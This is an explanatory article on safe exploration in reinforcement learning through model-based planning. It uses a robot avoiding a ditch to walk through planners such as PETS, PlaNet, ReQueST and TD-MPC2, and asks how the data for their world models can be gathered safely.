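# Safe exploration by model-based planning: how an agent that never trains its planner can still reach unsafe states

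## The problem of safe exploration and the case for planning

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn a task by acting in its surroundings without causing serious harm as it learns. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) acts, receives a score for what happened, and changes its behaviour to score better. The agent has to explore, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. This is dangerous because the agent cannot yet predict the effects of those actions well. A bad guess in an Atari game loses a few points, but a robot helicopter may crash into the ground.

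Some proposed solutions use planning. The agent simulates the consequences of several courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted outcome, so in principle it can discover a danger in simulation and avoid it in reality. Some planning agents choose actions with a fixed search procedure instead of a network trained by reinforcement learning, and only the models used in the search are learned from data.

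### A robot and a ditch

Leike and Reddy (2019), in the DeepMind post *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, illustrate the problem using a mobile robot that must not drive into a ditch. Suppose the robot carries parcels across a yard with the ditch along one side.

A *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, including where it is, how fast it is moving, and what its camera shows. An *action* is a command to the motors or the steering, and each action takes the robot from one state to the next. A *reward* is a number that scores a state or a step between states. For example, delivering a parcel earns a high reward. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, here a single crossing of the yard. An *unsafe state* is one the user never wants the robot to enter, such as lying in the ditch.

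Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a safety violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that braking immediately cannot prevent a collision. A robot rolling towards the ditch too fast to stop is also in an irrecoverable state, so a safety check that only detects whether the robot is already in the ditch will come too late.

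Leike and Reddy address what they call the hardest version of the problem. The agent starts with no information about how its environment works or where the unsafe states are, and it can learn about them only from a person's feedback.

### Why trial and error goes into the ditch

The standard way to teach the robot is to give it a *trained policy*, a network that maps states to actions and that reinforcement learning improves. At first the network's choices are close to random. Training then makes actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely. Researchers call an agent "model-free" if it learns this way, without a model of its surroundings. Such a robot learns to avoid the ditch from the low reward it receives there. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not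 avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. The robot might generalise from one fall to the whole length of the ditch, but it still has to fall at least once.

A model-free agent can enter unsafe states many times during training. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained one to collect apples in a simulated arena without walls. Even in the best case, it went over the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran a model-free agent in a car-racing game, where it spent roughly 50,000 training steps on grass, which counted as unsafe. Mild penalties probably account for part of both figures. The apple-collecting agent lost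 one point for each fall and gained one for each apple, while the car lost one point for each step on grass and gained ten for each new patch of road. But when Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty for a fall to five or ten points, the agent failed to learn the task at all. Both experiments took place in software, where a fall does no damage. On real hardware, random exploration can easily break a robot before it has learned anything, according to the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

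A very heavy penalty does not solve the problem either, even when training succeeds. In the video game Pong, Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen, and they set the penalty above anything the agent could earn in an episode. For the first few hours, a person blocked every such move. Once the blocking stopped, the agent kept entering the zone at a low rate that did not fall to zero. The researchers attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which continued training overwrites what a network learned earlier. As evidence, they kept blocking one version of the agent and counted its attempts to enter the zone. While training continued, it made about 0.012 attempts per episode. The rate dropped to 0.003 when the network's weights were frozen, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. During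 continued training, the network's probability for the forbidden action swung between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that learns by trial and error may therefore have to repeat a catastrophe from time to time to relearn to avoid it.

Designers can sometimes program safeguards against specific dangers. For example, a helicopter's controller can override the policy whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says this works well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. When the designers don't know all the dangers, the problem becomes circular. *DOPE* (2021), a paper on exploration with safety guarantees, points out that an agent must explore to learn how the environment responds to its actions, but needs that knowledge to tell which policies are safe. *DOPE* therefore assumes that the agent starts with one policy its designers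 already know is safe.

So the agent needs some knowledge that it didn't get by exploring, though perhaps not much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The person needs only a tiny bit of prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

### Simulating the ditch instead

A planning agent uses learned models to choose its actions. Its *world model*, which many papers call a dynamics model, is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its *reward model* is a learned function that predicts how a person would score a state or a transition between states. Its *planner* is a fixed search procedure that compares sequences of actions inside the world model and has no weights to train.

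Suppose the robot is a few metres from the ditch, and one of the sequences its planner compares is "full speed, hard left". The world model predicts that the front wheels will go over the edge, and the reward model predicts that a person would score this very badly, so the planner picks a different sequence. The fall occurs only in a *hypothetical trajectory*, a series of states and actions that a model generates and the robot never carries out. In model-predictive control (MPC), a common form of such planning, the robot carries out only the beginning of the chosen sequence and then plans again from its new state.

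At the end of their 2017 paper on trial and error, Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent with a good world model could learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, by exploring only the safe regions of its environment. They compare this to chemistry, where chemists know to avoid exposure to certain substances even if no human has ever been exposed to them. Chemists can do this because regularities they established in safe conditions also hold in dangerous ones. The robot would need something similar, perhaps an understanding of how wheels behave on slopes, learned on gentle ramps, that extends correctly to a steep bank.

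Thomas and colleagues add that engineers often have a fair idea of which outcomes would count as violations, such as a car on the wrong side of the road or a spike in a patient's blood glucose, without being able to say which actions lead to them. Model-free methods typically cannot use that knowledge until some violations have happened, but an agent with a model can use it beforehand by predicting forward from its current state.

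Leike and Reddy state the claim most clearly in the DeepMind post. They contrast MPC with algorithms that "learn through trial and error", and write that it enables an agent to "avoid unsafe states during deployment", because the agent can use its model "to anticipate the consequences of its actions". Here, "during deployment" means after the reward model has been trained. ReQueST, the method described in the post, trains that model on a person's judgements of hypothetical trajectories before the planner controls the agent.

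This kind of agent plans with a world model, consulting it each time it decides what to do. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this from learning from imagination, in which simulated experience trains a policy. *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, improves robot policies entirely inside a model that predicts video, so the trial and error still happens but the collisions are virtual. Thomas and colleagues' own algorithm also trains a policy partly on simulated experience. A policy trained this way may never query the world model again, but Wang and colleagues note that it can retain biases it picked up during training. A planner has no weights in which to retain them, and its choices depend on what the two models predict at the moment of decision.

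### The argument and its four conditions

Written out in full, the case for planning as a route to safe exploration runs as follows. An agent that chooses its actions by planning can learn a task and perform it without entering an unsafe state, provided that:

1. Whoever or whatever gathered the data for the world model and the reward model did so without entering unsafe states.
2. The reward model marks unsafe states as bad, including those that nobody has ever visited.
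3. The world model is right about the plans that the planner considers.
4. The planner looks far enough ahead, adds up the scores in a suitable way and searches widely enough that the danger shows up and the dangerous plan loses.

A failure in any one of these can put the robot in the ditch. If the data-gathering was unsafe, the robot was in the ditch before the planner ran. If the reward model is at fault, the planner may predict the fall accurately but not penalize it. If the world model is at fault, the simulation shows firm ground where there is none. Even with two excellent models, the planner may look one second ahead when the robot needs two to stop, give a quick delivery more weight than a fall, or never try the action sequence that brakes in time.

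The world model can meet the condition without being accurate everywhere. Wang and colleagues observe that the planner's search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most, so an error about a corner of the yard that no plan passes through is harmless. But a good average score on recorded driving does not show that the model meets the condition, because the planner may consider manoeuvres that the recordings do not contain.

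A theorem by Thomas and colleagues combines the last three conditions. They assume that an engineer specifies the set of unsafe states, so the agent does not have to learn which states are bad. They also assume a calibrated world model, one that outputs a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. Finally, they assume a limit on the number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation itself, and they use that limit to set a penalty large enough to outweigh any reward collected along the way. Under these assumptions, the agent's best action is safe in any state where at least one action still has a sufficiently high value under the model's most pessimistic predictions. The theorem does not cover how the data is collected, and their practical algorithm collects its first data with a random policy.

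The four conditions also assume that the robot's sensors report its position correctly, that its motors carry out the plan, and that a safe course exists from its starting point. Wang and colleagues treat sensing, memory and execution as separate stages in their account of how errors turn into unsafe decisions. In their example, a robot's internal state no longer includes a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop.

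### What it means never to train the planner

For a trained policy, trial and error does two jobs at once. It supplies information about the world and about what people want, and it adjusts the weights that choose the actions. A planner has no such weights, so the second job disappears. Rahtz and colleagues give this as part of the appeal of MPC, which needs "no additional training" once the world model and the reward model are complete. The forgetting that Saunders and colleagues found in Pong has no direct counterpart in the planner either, since the planner works out afresh at each decision that the ditch is a bad idea. (The two models are another matter. They are networks, and further training can change what they predict.)

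The robot's world model still has to learn that wheels slip on wet grass, and its reward model has to learn that people don't want the robot in a ditch. The lesson about ditches requires no accident, because a person can look at a picture of an imaginary robot in an imaginary ditch and say that it is bad. But a learned model can only pick up how wheels behave on wet grass from records of something that really moved, or from a simulator that somebody has already built. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the research paper behind the DeepMind post, makes the same distinction. Its method only has to imagine unsafe states while it learns the reward model, but the exploration that supplies data for the world model may visit them.

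Whether training appears perfectly safe depends on when one starts counting unsafe states. Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states in training for every method that learned inside the world model, compared with 50,000 steps on the grass for the model-free agent. But their count starts after the world model's data have been collected, and those data included some deliberately unsafe driving.

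## How a planner chooses an action

Model-predictive control turns a world model and a reward model into behaviour by running one short loop at every step. Suppose the parcel robot stands a few metres from the ditch and the delivery point lies on the other side. Each time round the loop, the robot does the following:

1. It encodes its latest sensor readings as a state. When the readings are camera images, an extra network (the encoder) compresses them into a much shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*.
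2. It proposes many sequences of future actions, such as "straight ahead five times" or "left, left, straight, right, right".
3. It rolls each sequence through the world model. The model predicts the next state from the current state and the first action, then the state after that from its own prediction and the second action, and so on up to the planning horizon.
4. It scores every step of each hypothetical trajectory with the reward model and adds up the scores.
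5. It carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest total.
6. It reads its sensors again and starts over.

The robot discards most of the plan it has just chosen and plans again, so it can correct for prediction errors. If the wheels slip and it ends up half a metre nearer the ditch than predicted, the next round of planning starts from its actual position. Some systems replan less often. *Progress-JEPA* (2026), a method for planning over latent states, carries out a block of actions before it plans again, so the later actions in each block are based on an older observation.

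*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes PlaNet, an agent that sees its surroundings only through camera images. PlaNet learns to reconstruct those images during training, but its planner doesn't need to generate images of the future because the reward model predicts reward directly from the latent state. Skipping that step makes the planner fast enough to compare thousands of action sequences before each action.

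### The objective

Reddy and colleagues give their ReQueST agent a decision rule that, in compact form, is:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_0}\; \max_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\; \sum_{k=0}^{H} \hat{R}(\hat{s}_k, a_k), \qquad \hat{s}_0 = s, \qquad \hat{s}_k = \mathbb{E}_\phi[s_k \mid s, a_0,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the agent takes in its present state $s$. It is the best choice of $a_0$, the first action of a plan whose later actions are $a_1$ to $a_H$. The reward model is $\hat{R}$. The sum starts from the present state, and each later $\hat{s}_k$ is the state the world model, with weights $\phi$, predicts after $k$ steps, given the actions up to that point.

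The inner maximum finds the best continuation for each possible first action, and the outer maximum picks the first action whose best continuation has the highest total. The planner therefore scores an action by the best future that action allows, even if that future requires the robot to brake perfectly two steps later.

$H$ sets the planning horizon. The sum has $H+1$ terms because it includes the present action and the $H$ actions after it. Reddy and colleagues set $H$ to 500 in a two-dimensional navigation task and to 50 in a car-racing game. Their sum gives every reward full weight, however late it comes. *Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses a common variant that multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, a fall ten steps ahead counts less than an immediate fall.

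The expectation signs also matter for safety, because the rule gives the reward model one average state per step, and that average can be safe even when some of the possible states are not. Suppose a turn on wet grass is equally likely to leave the robot three metres short of the ditch or one metre past its edge. The average position is one metre short of the edge, which is safe and scores 0. But if falling in scores −10, the average of the two rewards is −5.

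*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes PETS, an agent that simulates 20 copies of the robot for each action sequence and averages the rewards they collect instead. PETS uses five separately trained networks to predict the copies' movements. PlaNet samples a single trajectory for each sequence. Hafner and colleagues found that enough for their tasks because it left more computing time for trying other sequences.

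### Two routes to the goal

A small example shows how the sum can keep the robot out of the ditch. It uses the rewards from Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, where the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The reward for each step is −10 in the unsafe region, +1 in the goal and 0 anywhere else.

The robot can take a short route, which enters the ditch on the first step and reaches the goal on the second, or a detour, which reaches the goal on the fourth step. For this calculation, we assume the robot can climb out of the ditch. On either route, it stays in the goal once it arrives. The planner looks five steps ahead, so $H=4$ in the formula above.

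| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −10 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −6 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner chooses the detour, so the robot takes the detour's first step and plans again. The goal is now three steps away and the planner still looks five steps ahead, so the rest of the detour scores 3.

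The robot has avoided the ditch without ever having been in it. This result depends on the size of the penalty and the length of the planning horizon. With a mild enough penalty, the short route would score highest, and with a three-step horizon, the detour would score no better than standing still.

### Ways to search

The example had only three plans to compare, but a real planner has too many possible plans to list. A robot that could only steer left, steer right or go straight would have 531,441 possible twelve-step plans. Most robots have continuous controls, so the number of possible plans is infinite. The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that appears in many of these experiments, takes six numbers per action, so a twelve-step plan for it consists of 72 numbers.

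The simplest search is *random shooting*. As Paolo and colleagues describe it, the planner generates a fixed number of random action sequences, simulates each from the current state, and takes the first action of the best one. This is easy to program and run in parallel. But the planner doesn't use the results from one sequence to choose the next, and it becomes less likely to find a good sequence as plans grow longer or actions more complex.

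The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) searches in rounds. PlaNet's version starts from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over each number in the plan, with mean 0 and variance 1. It draws 1,000 sequences of twelve actions, simulates and scores them, and keeps the best 100. It then sets the mean and spread of the distribution to match those 100 and draws another 1,000. After ten rounds it carries out the mean of the first action. One decision therefore takes 10,000 simulated trajectories and 120,000 predicted steps. PlaNet repeats each action two to eight times, depending on the task, so a twelve-action plan covers 24 to 96 steps in the environment.

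CEM adjusts its means and spreads as it searches, but this does not train the planner, because PlaNet discards them after every action and starts again from mean 0. Hafner and colleagues designed it this way so that the planner would not get stuck on an earlier plan.

Chua and colleagues compared CEM with random shooting on the half-cheetah, planning with the simulator itself so that errors in a learned model wouldn't affect the comparison. Both methods tried 2,500 sequences, CEM in five rounds of 500 and random shooting all at once, and CEM earned significantly more reward. Hafner and colleagues also found that CEM beat random shooting, but they gave CEM 10,000 sequences per action and random shooting only 1,000. The experiment by Chua and colleagues is therefore better evidence that the refinement itself helps.

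*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) also draws sequences from a distribution and refines it over several rounds. It uses a weighted average in which better sequences count for more. In the usual form, a sequence with total reward $R_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the average favours the best sequences. If the planner had only the short route and the detour to average, a temperature of 1 would give the short route 0.03 per cent of the weight. A temperature of 8 would give it 27 per cent, and the resulting plan would pass closer to the ditch than the detour does.

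The mean of several good sequences can itself be bad. Suppose half of the best sequences pass the ditch on the left and half on the right. Their mean leads straight into the ditch. Further rounds usually fix this, because the samples drift to one side, but the method doesn't guarantee it. PlaNet's planner returns the mean of its last round without simulating it. *Progress-JEPA* includes the current mean among the sequences it scores in each round, which helps the planner move away from a bad mean, but it doesn't score the final mean either.

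The ReQueST agent searches by *gradient ascent on the actions*. Its world model and reward model are neural networks, so the planner can calculate how a slight change to each action would change the predicted total. It shifts every action a little in the direction that raises the total, then repeats. Reddy and colleagues do this with Adam, an optimizer normally used to train a network's weights, but they keep the weights fixed and use it to change only the plan.

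Gradients use information that random sampling ignores, but they only point to better plans nearby. If the first guess runs through the middle of a wide ditch, turning the wheel slightly leads to another part of the same ditch, and the score may hardly change. The search can then stop at a poor plan even though a good detour exists. Researchers have also disagreed about how much computation gradients require. Chua and colleagues chose MPC partly because it let them avoid gradient calculations, while Hafner and colleagues suggested that gradient-based planning could make PlaNet more efficient.

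### Shooting and collocation

In all four searches, the planner chooses only the actions, and the world model predicts the states that follow. Engineers call this *shooting*, by analogy with aiming a gun and seeing where the shot lands. If the world model is accurate, the robot can follow any trajectory that a shooting method produces.

In *collocation*, the planner chooses the states as well as the actions. It might start with a line of positions from the robot to the goal and a list of actions, then adjust both until each action leads from one position to the next. The world model acts as a constraint or a penalty on the trajectory. This can make long plans easier to optimize, because each constraint or penalty links only two neighbouring states, whereas in shooting a small change to the first action alters every later state. But an unfinished solution may contain steps the robot could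 not take, such as a jump across the ditch.

ReQueST uses collocation for a different purpose, to generate hypothetical trajectories for a person to judge. It weighs how informative each trajectory is against how plausible it is under the world model. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues set the weight on plausibility to zero, so the method could place the imaginary agent inside the trap in a single step, however far away it started. The agent could never drive such a trajectory, but it is useful for asking a person about the trap. In the car-racing game, choosing states freely produced trajectories that people would not have understood, so Reddy and colleagues used shooting instead. For choosing real actions, the decision rule above always takes its states from the world model.

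### What different agents train

PETS and PlaNet are the clearest examples of agents that only plan. PETS trains only a world model. Its designers supply the reward function, and CEM uses both to choose actions. PlaNet works from images, so it also trains an encoder and a reward model, but Hafner and colleagues state that it has no policy network and no value network (a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state).

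Their main appeal at the time was how little experience they needed. On the half-cheetah, PETS matched two leading model-free algorithms, using an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization. On each of four simulated tasks, it reached the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization in fewer than 100 trials. Chua and colleagues put this at under 100,000 time steps, or about 17 minutes of simulated time for most of the tasks. The learning curves behind these results plot the highest reward reached so far, so they can never go down and wouldn't show a trial that went badly wrong.

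Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six simulated tasks with images as input and compared it with published results for D4PG, a strong model-free algorithm. PlaNet trained for 1,000 episodes and D4PG for 100,000. The researchers estimated from D4PG's training curves that it had needed about 200 times as many episodes on average to reach PlaNet's final scores, with a range from 40 to more than 500 times.

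PlaNet's final scores were close to D4PG's on some tasks, higher on one (running, 662 against 524) and clearly lower on another (spinning an object with a finger, 700 against 985). When Hafner and colleagues ran the same planner with the true simulator in place of the learned model, it scored 825 on the finger task. Errors in the world model can therefore explain only part of PlaNet's shortfall there, because the planner, with its fixed horizon and limited search, scored below D4PG's trained policy even with perfect predictions.

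These comparisons date from 2018, and newer model-free algorithms may need less data than the ones PETS and PlaNet beat. The comparisons are still relevant to safe exploration because, as Paolo and colleagues point out, an agent that interacts less with a real system has fewer chances to enter an unsafe state. But they offer no direct evidence that PETS or PlaNet is safe, because neither experiment counted unsafe states. Both agents also collected their first data by acting at random.

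Dreamer, a later family of agents, uses its world model to train a policy. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes DreamerV3 as optimizing a policy on trajectories generated by a learned model. When the agent acts, the policy network outputs an action without any search, so each decision takes little compute.

TD-MPC2, the agent that Hansen and colleagues introduce, combines the two approaches. It trains five components together: an encoder, a world model, a reward model, a value function and a policy. At each step it still plans with MPPI, but some of the sequences it considers come from the policy, and the rest from the usual distribution. It starts each search from its previous plan, shifted by one step, where PlaNet starts from scratch. The score of a plan is the sum of its discounted rewards plus the value function's estimate for the final state:

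$$\sum_{h=t}^{t+H-1} \gamma^{h-t} R(z_h,a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_{t+H},a_{t+H})$$

Here $z$ is the latent state, $t$ is the present step and $Q$ is the value function. The extra term addresses a weakness of plain MPC, which optimizes only the steps within its horizon. If the robot's plan ends on a slope that leads down to the ditch ten steps later, a planner with a short horizon does not account for the ditch, but a good value function gives that final state a low estimate. The robot therefore depends on a trained network for everything beyond the horizon. Within the horizon, the planner still checks the policy's suggestions, so a bad suggestion does no harm if the models score it correctly and the search has found something better.

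| Agent | What it trains | How it picks an action |
|---|---|---|
| PETS | World model | CEM search |
| PlaNet | Encoder, world model, reward model | CEM search |
| DreamerV3 | World model and a policy trained inside it | Policy network |
| TD-MPC2 | Encoder, world model, reward model, value function, policy | MPPI search, with suggestions from the policy |

The argument for safe exploration by planning fits PETS and PlaNet best. It holds only partly for TD-MPC2, because the value function and policy both learn from experience and can be wrong about the ditch.

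### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers still build agents that plan at decision time. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) freezes a network trained on video, then trains a world model on top of it to predict how a robot's actions change the scene. The robot handles objects by planning with this model in an MPC loop. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), training the world model took less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, and the system could plan for real robot arms without training on the specific task. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) controls robot hands and grippers with CEM and replans from each new observation. It starts its search from a distribution fitted to actions in its training data, so its first proposals resemble movements the world model was trained on.

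*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) is one successor to TD-MPC2's mixed design. It keeps the MPPI search at every step and trains several value functions. When their estimates for a plan's final state disagree, the planner lowers that plan's score.

Many recent planners have no reward model in the sense used here. In *LaLa-World* (2026), the user supplies an observation of the desired outcome, and the planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the encoded goal. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses the same kind of score. This avoids collecting human judgements, but the score ignores everything before the last predicted state. In the two-route example, the short route and the detour both have the robot at the goal after five steps, so both get a perfect score. Even if the world model predicted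 the fall in full detail, the score would not favour the detour. The argument for safe exploration applies to this kind of planner only if the score also includes a penalty for unsafe states.

The other obstacle is computing time. Chua and colleagues note that a robot should make at least 20 decisions per second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each search. Small world models can run this fast, but large ones that generate video may not. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports an attempt to plan with such a model for a four-legged robot that had to push a cube. The researchers simplified the model's predictions and ran only one round of CEM per action, with 128 simulated trajectories, about a hundredth of the number PlaNet uses. Real-time control still required at least 16 H200 graphics processors, which are among the more powerful data-centre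 chips. They concluded that with a world model of this size it is still necessary to train a policy, which chooses actions without first simulating their results.

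## Where exploration remains: gathering data for the world model

A planner cannot predict anything without a world model, and a world model has to learn from records of real movement. Someone or something must therefore drive the robot around the yard first. This driving is the exploration that remains when an agent stops learning by trial and error, and the first condition of the case for planning is that the robot reaches no unsafe states during it.

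ReQueST does not guarantee this, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge. Its first step collects trajectories without human involvement. In their experiments, they used random policies for this step, both to keep the experiments simple and because such policies reach a wide variety of states, which in the yard might include the bottom of the ditch.

Their test of safe exploration avoided the problem. It used the navigation task, for which the researchers wrote the world model by hand:

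$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(s_t + a_t,\ \sigma^2)$$

The next position $s_{t+1}$ is the current position $s_t$ plus the agent's velocity $a_t$ and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. This formula is the same inside and outside the trap, and nobody had to gather data to find it. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can learn about a trap nobody has visited, but it provides no evidence that a world model can.

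### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Reddy and colleagues reply that the same world model can serve any number of later tasks, so the fixed number of unsafe states visited to build it can be averaged over all of them. If the parcel robot falls into the ditch 20 times during data collection and then learns 100 jobs, that is one fall for every five jobs. The model-free apple collector in the experiment by Rahtz and colleagues went over the edge more than 900 times while learning a single job.

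This is a good reply as long as the robot and the yard stay the same, because ReQueST assumes that the environment responds to actions in the same way during training and afterwards. New tyres or a frozen yard would break that assumption, so the robot would need new data. It would also need new data to work in a part of the yard where conditions differ from those in the records.

The reply also works only if people are willing to average the harm over many jobs, as they are with dents. But if the first fall destroys the only robot, there are no later jobs to average over, and if the robot injures a passer-by, a low average harm per job does not make the injury acceptable.

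Reddy and colleagues also suggest replacing the random trajectories with safe demonstrations by an expert, or with examples of past failures. Using past failures requires no new accidents. A company that has run delivery robots for years may already have camera and motor recordings of several falls. But a heavier robot may tip over at a different angle than the robots in the recordings, and the recordings cover only the kinds of accident that have already happened.

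### Learning about the edge without going over it

Safe demonstrations have a different weakness: they lack accidents to learn from. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes much the same circular problem for world models that *DOPE* raises for policies, because an accurate model has to learn from potentially unsafe states. If the data include accidents, somebody has to bear the damage. But a world model trained without examples of a wheel leaving the ground may predict more grass where that would happen.

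How much this matters depends on what the world model has to predict. If the reward model marks the edge of the ditch as bad, the world model only has to predict that a plan reaches the edge, not how the robot would bounce at the bottom. It can learn this from the robot driving on the same kind of grass elsewhere. The navigation task is the ideal case because the agent moves by the same rule everywhere.

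Irrecoverable states are harder to learn about safely. To know when it is too late to brake, the robot needs data on hard braking at high speed on the slope above the ditch. A careful driver never brakes hard there, so careful driving produces no such data. The driver could practise on a similar slope with no ditch, but somebody would have to know that the two slopes are similar enough.

Gathering data with random actions can take the agent into any unsafe state within reach, yet may still miss the danger the model most needs to learn about. In the navigation task, the agent started training in the corner opposite the trap, and Reddy and colleagues note that random actions rarely took it to the trap. Safe demonstrations put a person in control, as Rahtz and colleagues did in their apple-collecting arena. These demonstrations are only as safe as the person's driving, and they contain little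 data about the region a good driver avoids.

Existing logs, such as the robot videos used to train V-JEPA 2, add no new risk, but nobody chose them to cover this robot's ditch. Reddy and colleagues also warn that learning a world model purely from *off-policy* data, meaning data from behavior other than the agent's own, can be difficult in complex visual environments.

One proposal for future work is to train the model step by step on data the agent itself collects. PETS and PlaNet already do this after their first random trials. The data then cover the states that the planner's plans lead to, so each round of training can correct the errors that affected the planner's decisions. But the agent acts on those errors before training can correct them.

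Latyshev and colleagues' agent, SPOWL, also collects its own data. It builds on TD-MPC2 and adds models that predict *cost*, a separate number that penalizes safety violations. These models learn from costs the agent has already incurred. SPOWL compares the planner's action with one proposed by a trained policy and carries out the planner's action only if its estimated value is at least as high for reward and no higher for cost. This makes SPOWL less dependent on a poor world model, but both estimates come from the same experience.

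Latyshev and colleagues measure the costs of evaluation episodes and a *cost rate*, the average cost per time step across the whole of training. The cost rate is the more relevant measure for the first condition because it includes the harm done while the agent was still learning. Even a very low rate can mean many accidents. If each violation has a cost of 1, a rate of 0.001 over a million steps means 1,000 violations. Such violations are harmless in a simulator, where these tests were run.

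| Source of data | Risk while gathering it | What the world model may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | The robot can enter any unsafe state within reach | Places that random movement rarely reaches |
| Safe demonstrations | Low, if the demonstrator is careful and skilled | The area near the edge and beyond it |
| Existing logs | No new accidents | Situations and machines that the logs don't cover |
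| The planner's own trips | The robot acts on a model that is still partly wrong | Places the planner sees no advantage in visiting |

### Exploring on purpose and by mistake

A planner that gathers its own data may seek out unfamiliar states or reach them without trying to. In an online exchange with Evan Hubinger in 2019 and 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew a distinction that helps separate the two cases.

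*Across-episode exploration* means trying actions to gather training data for later episodes, even though the agent may do worse in the current one. For example, a robot that drives up to the ditch to find out how steep it is will deliver today's parcel late. Shah pointed out that human designers program this exploration into the learning algorithm, for example as an occasional random action or a bonus for novelty.

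*Within-episode exploration* means gathering information because it helps in the current episode. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its designers varied the game's settings during training, and the system learned to check how much health a monster called Roshan had in each match. The designers didn't have to add a separate incentive for checking, because the information helped the system win that match.

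Hubinger argued that research on safe exploration is about making across-episode exploration less harmful. He objected to the common definition of safe exploration as the agent making no accidental mistakes. If an accident is a failure by the agent's own standards, he said, then preventing accidents just means making the agent more competent, which most machine learning research already does.

Shah answered that people who use this definition judge accidents from the standpoint of an engineer outside the system. From that standpoint, it makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car can complete its training without a collision. He asked Hubinger for a case that satisfied one definition but not the other. Hubinger didn't give one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear enough meaning. He was also interested in a different problem, how an agent might explore to find out whether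 it has the right objective. For the parcel robot, Shah's standpoint is the useful one, because the user wants the robot to stay out of the ditch whatever it is trying to do.

Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, a set of test environments for safe exploration, questioned the distinction. He expected the boundaries between episodes to fade, since humans learn without them, and the two kinds of exploration to merge as a result. For example, a robot that works in the same yard all year has no obvious point where one episode ends. Shah replied that even then, one could still ask whether the training process itself rewards the exploration or the exploration comes from somewhere else.

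ReQueST's planner maximizes a sum that has no term for getting better data in later episodes, so it does not deliberately explore across episodes.

The robot has little reason to explore within an episode either. Each of its plans is a list of actions fixed in advance, so no plan can take the form "look round the hedge, then turn left if the path is clear". Stopping to look uses up a step without raising the predicted total. When the robot plans again, it uses whatever it has happened to see, but it doesn't go anywhere just to see more.

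The agent can still end up in unknown states by mistake. Suppose a robot's world model has no data about the bank beside a ditch and wrongly predicts that the bank is a firm shortcut. The planner picks the shortcut, and the robot slides into the ditch. The fall then goes into the training data, where it is as informative as a deliberate experiment would have been.

Designers who want the model to improve faster can add a bonus to the planner's objective:

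$$\sum_{k=0}^{H} \left[ \hat{R}(\hat{s}_k, a_k) + \beta\, u(\hat{s}_k, a_k) \right]$$

Here $u$ measures how uncertain the world model is about a step. A common choice is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of predictions among several separately trained models. The number $\beta$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose a familiar detour has a predicted reward of 2 and no uncertainty, and a route over the unvisited bank has a predicted reward of 1 and a total uncertainty of 3. With $\beta = 0$, the robot takes the detour. With $\beta = 0.5$, the route over the bank scores 2.5, so the robot goes there to find out what the bank is like.

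The bonus reintroduces deliberate exploration across episodes and the danger that comes with it, though algorithms such as ActSafe and SOOPER are designed to keep that exploration within safety limits. A negative $\beta$ makes the robot avoid the bank, so the model never learns whether the bank was safe.

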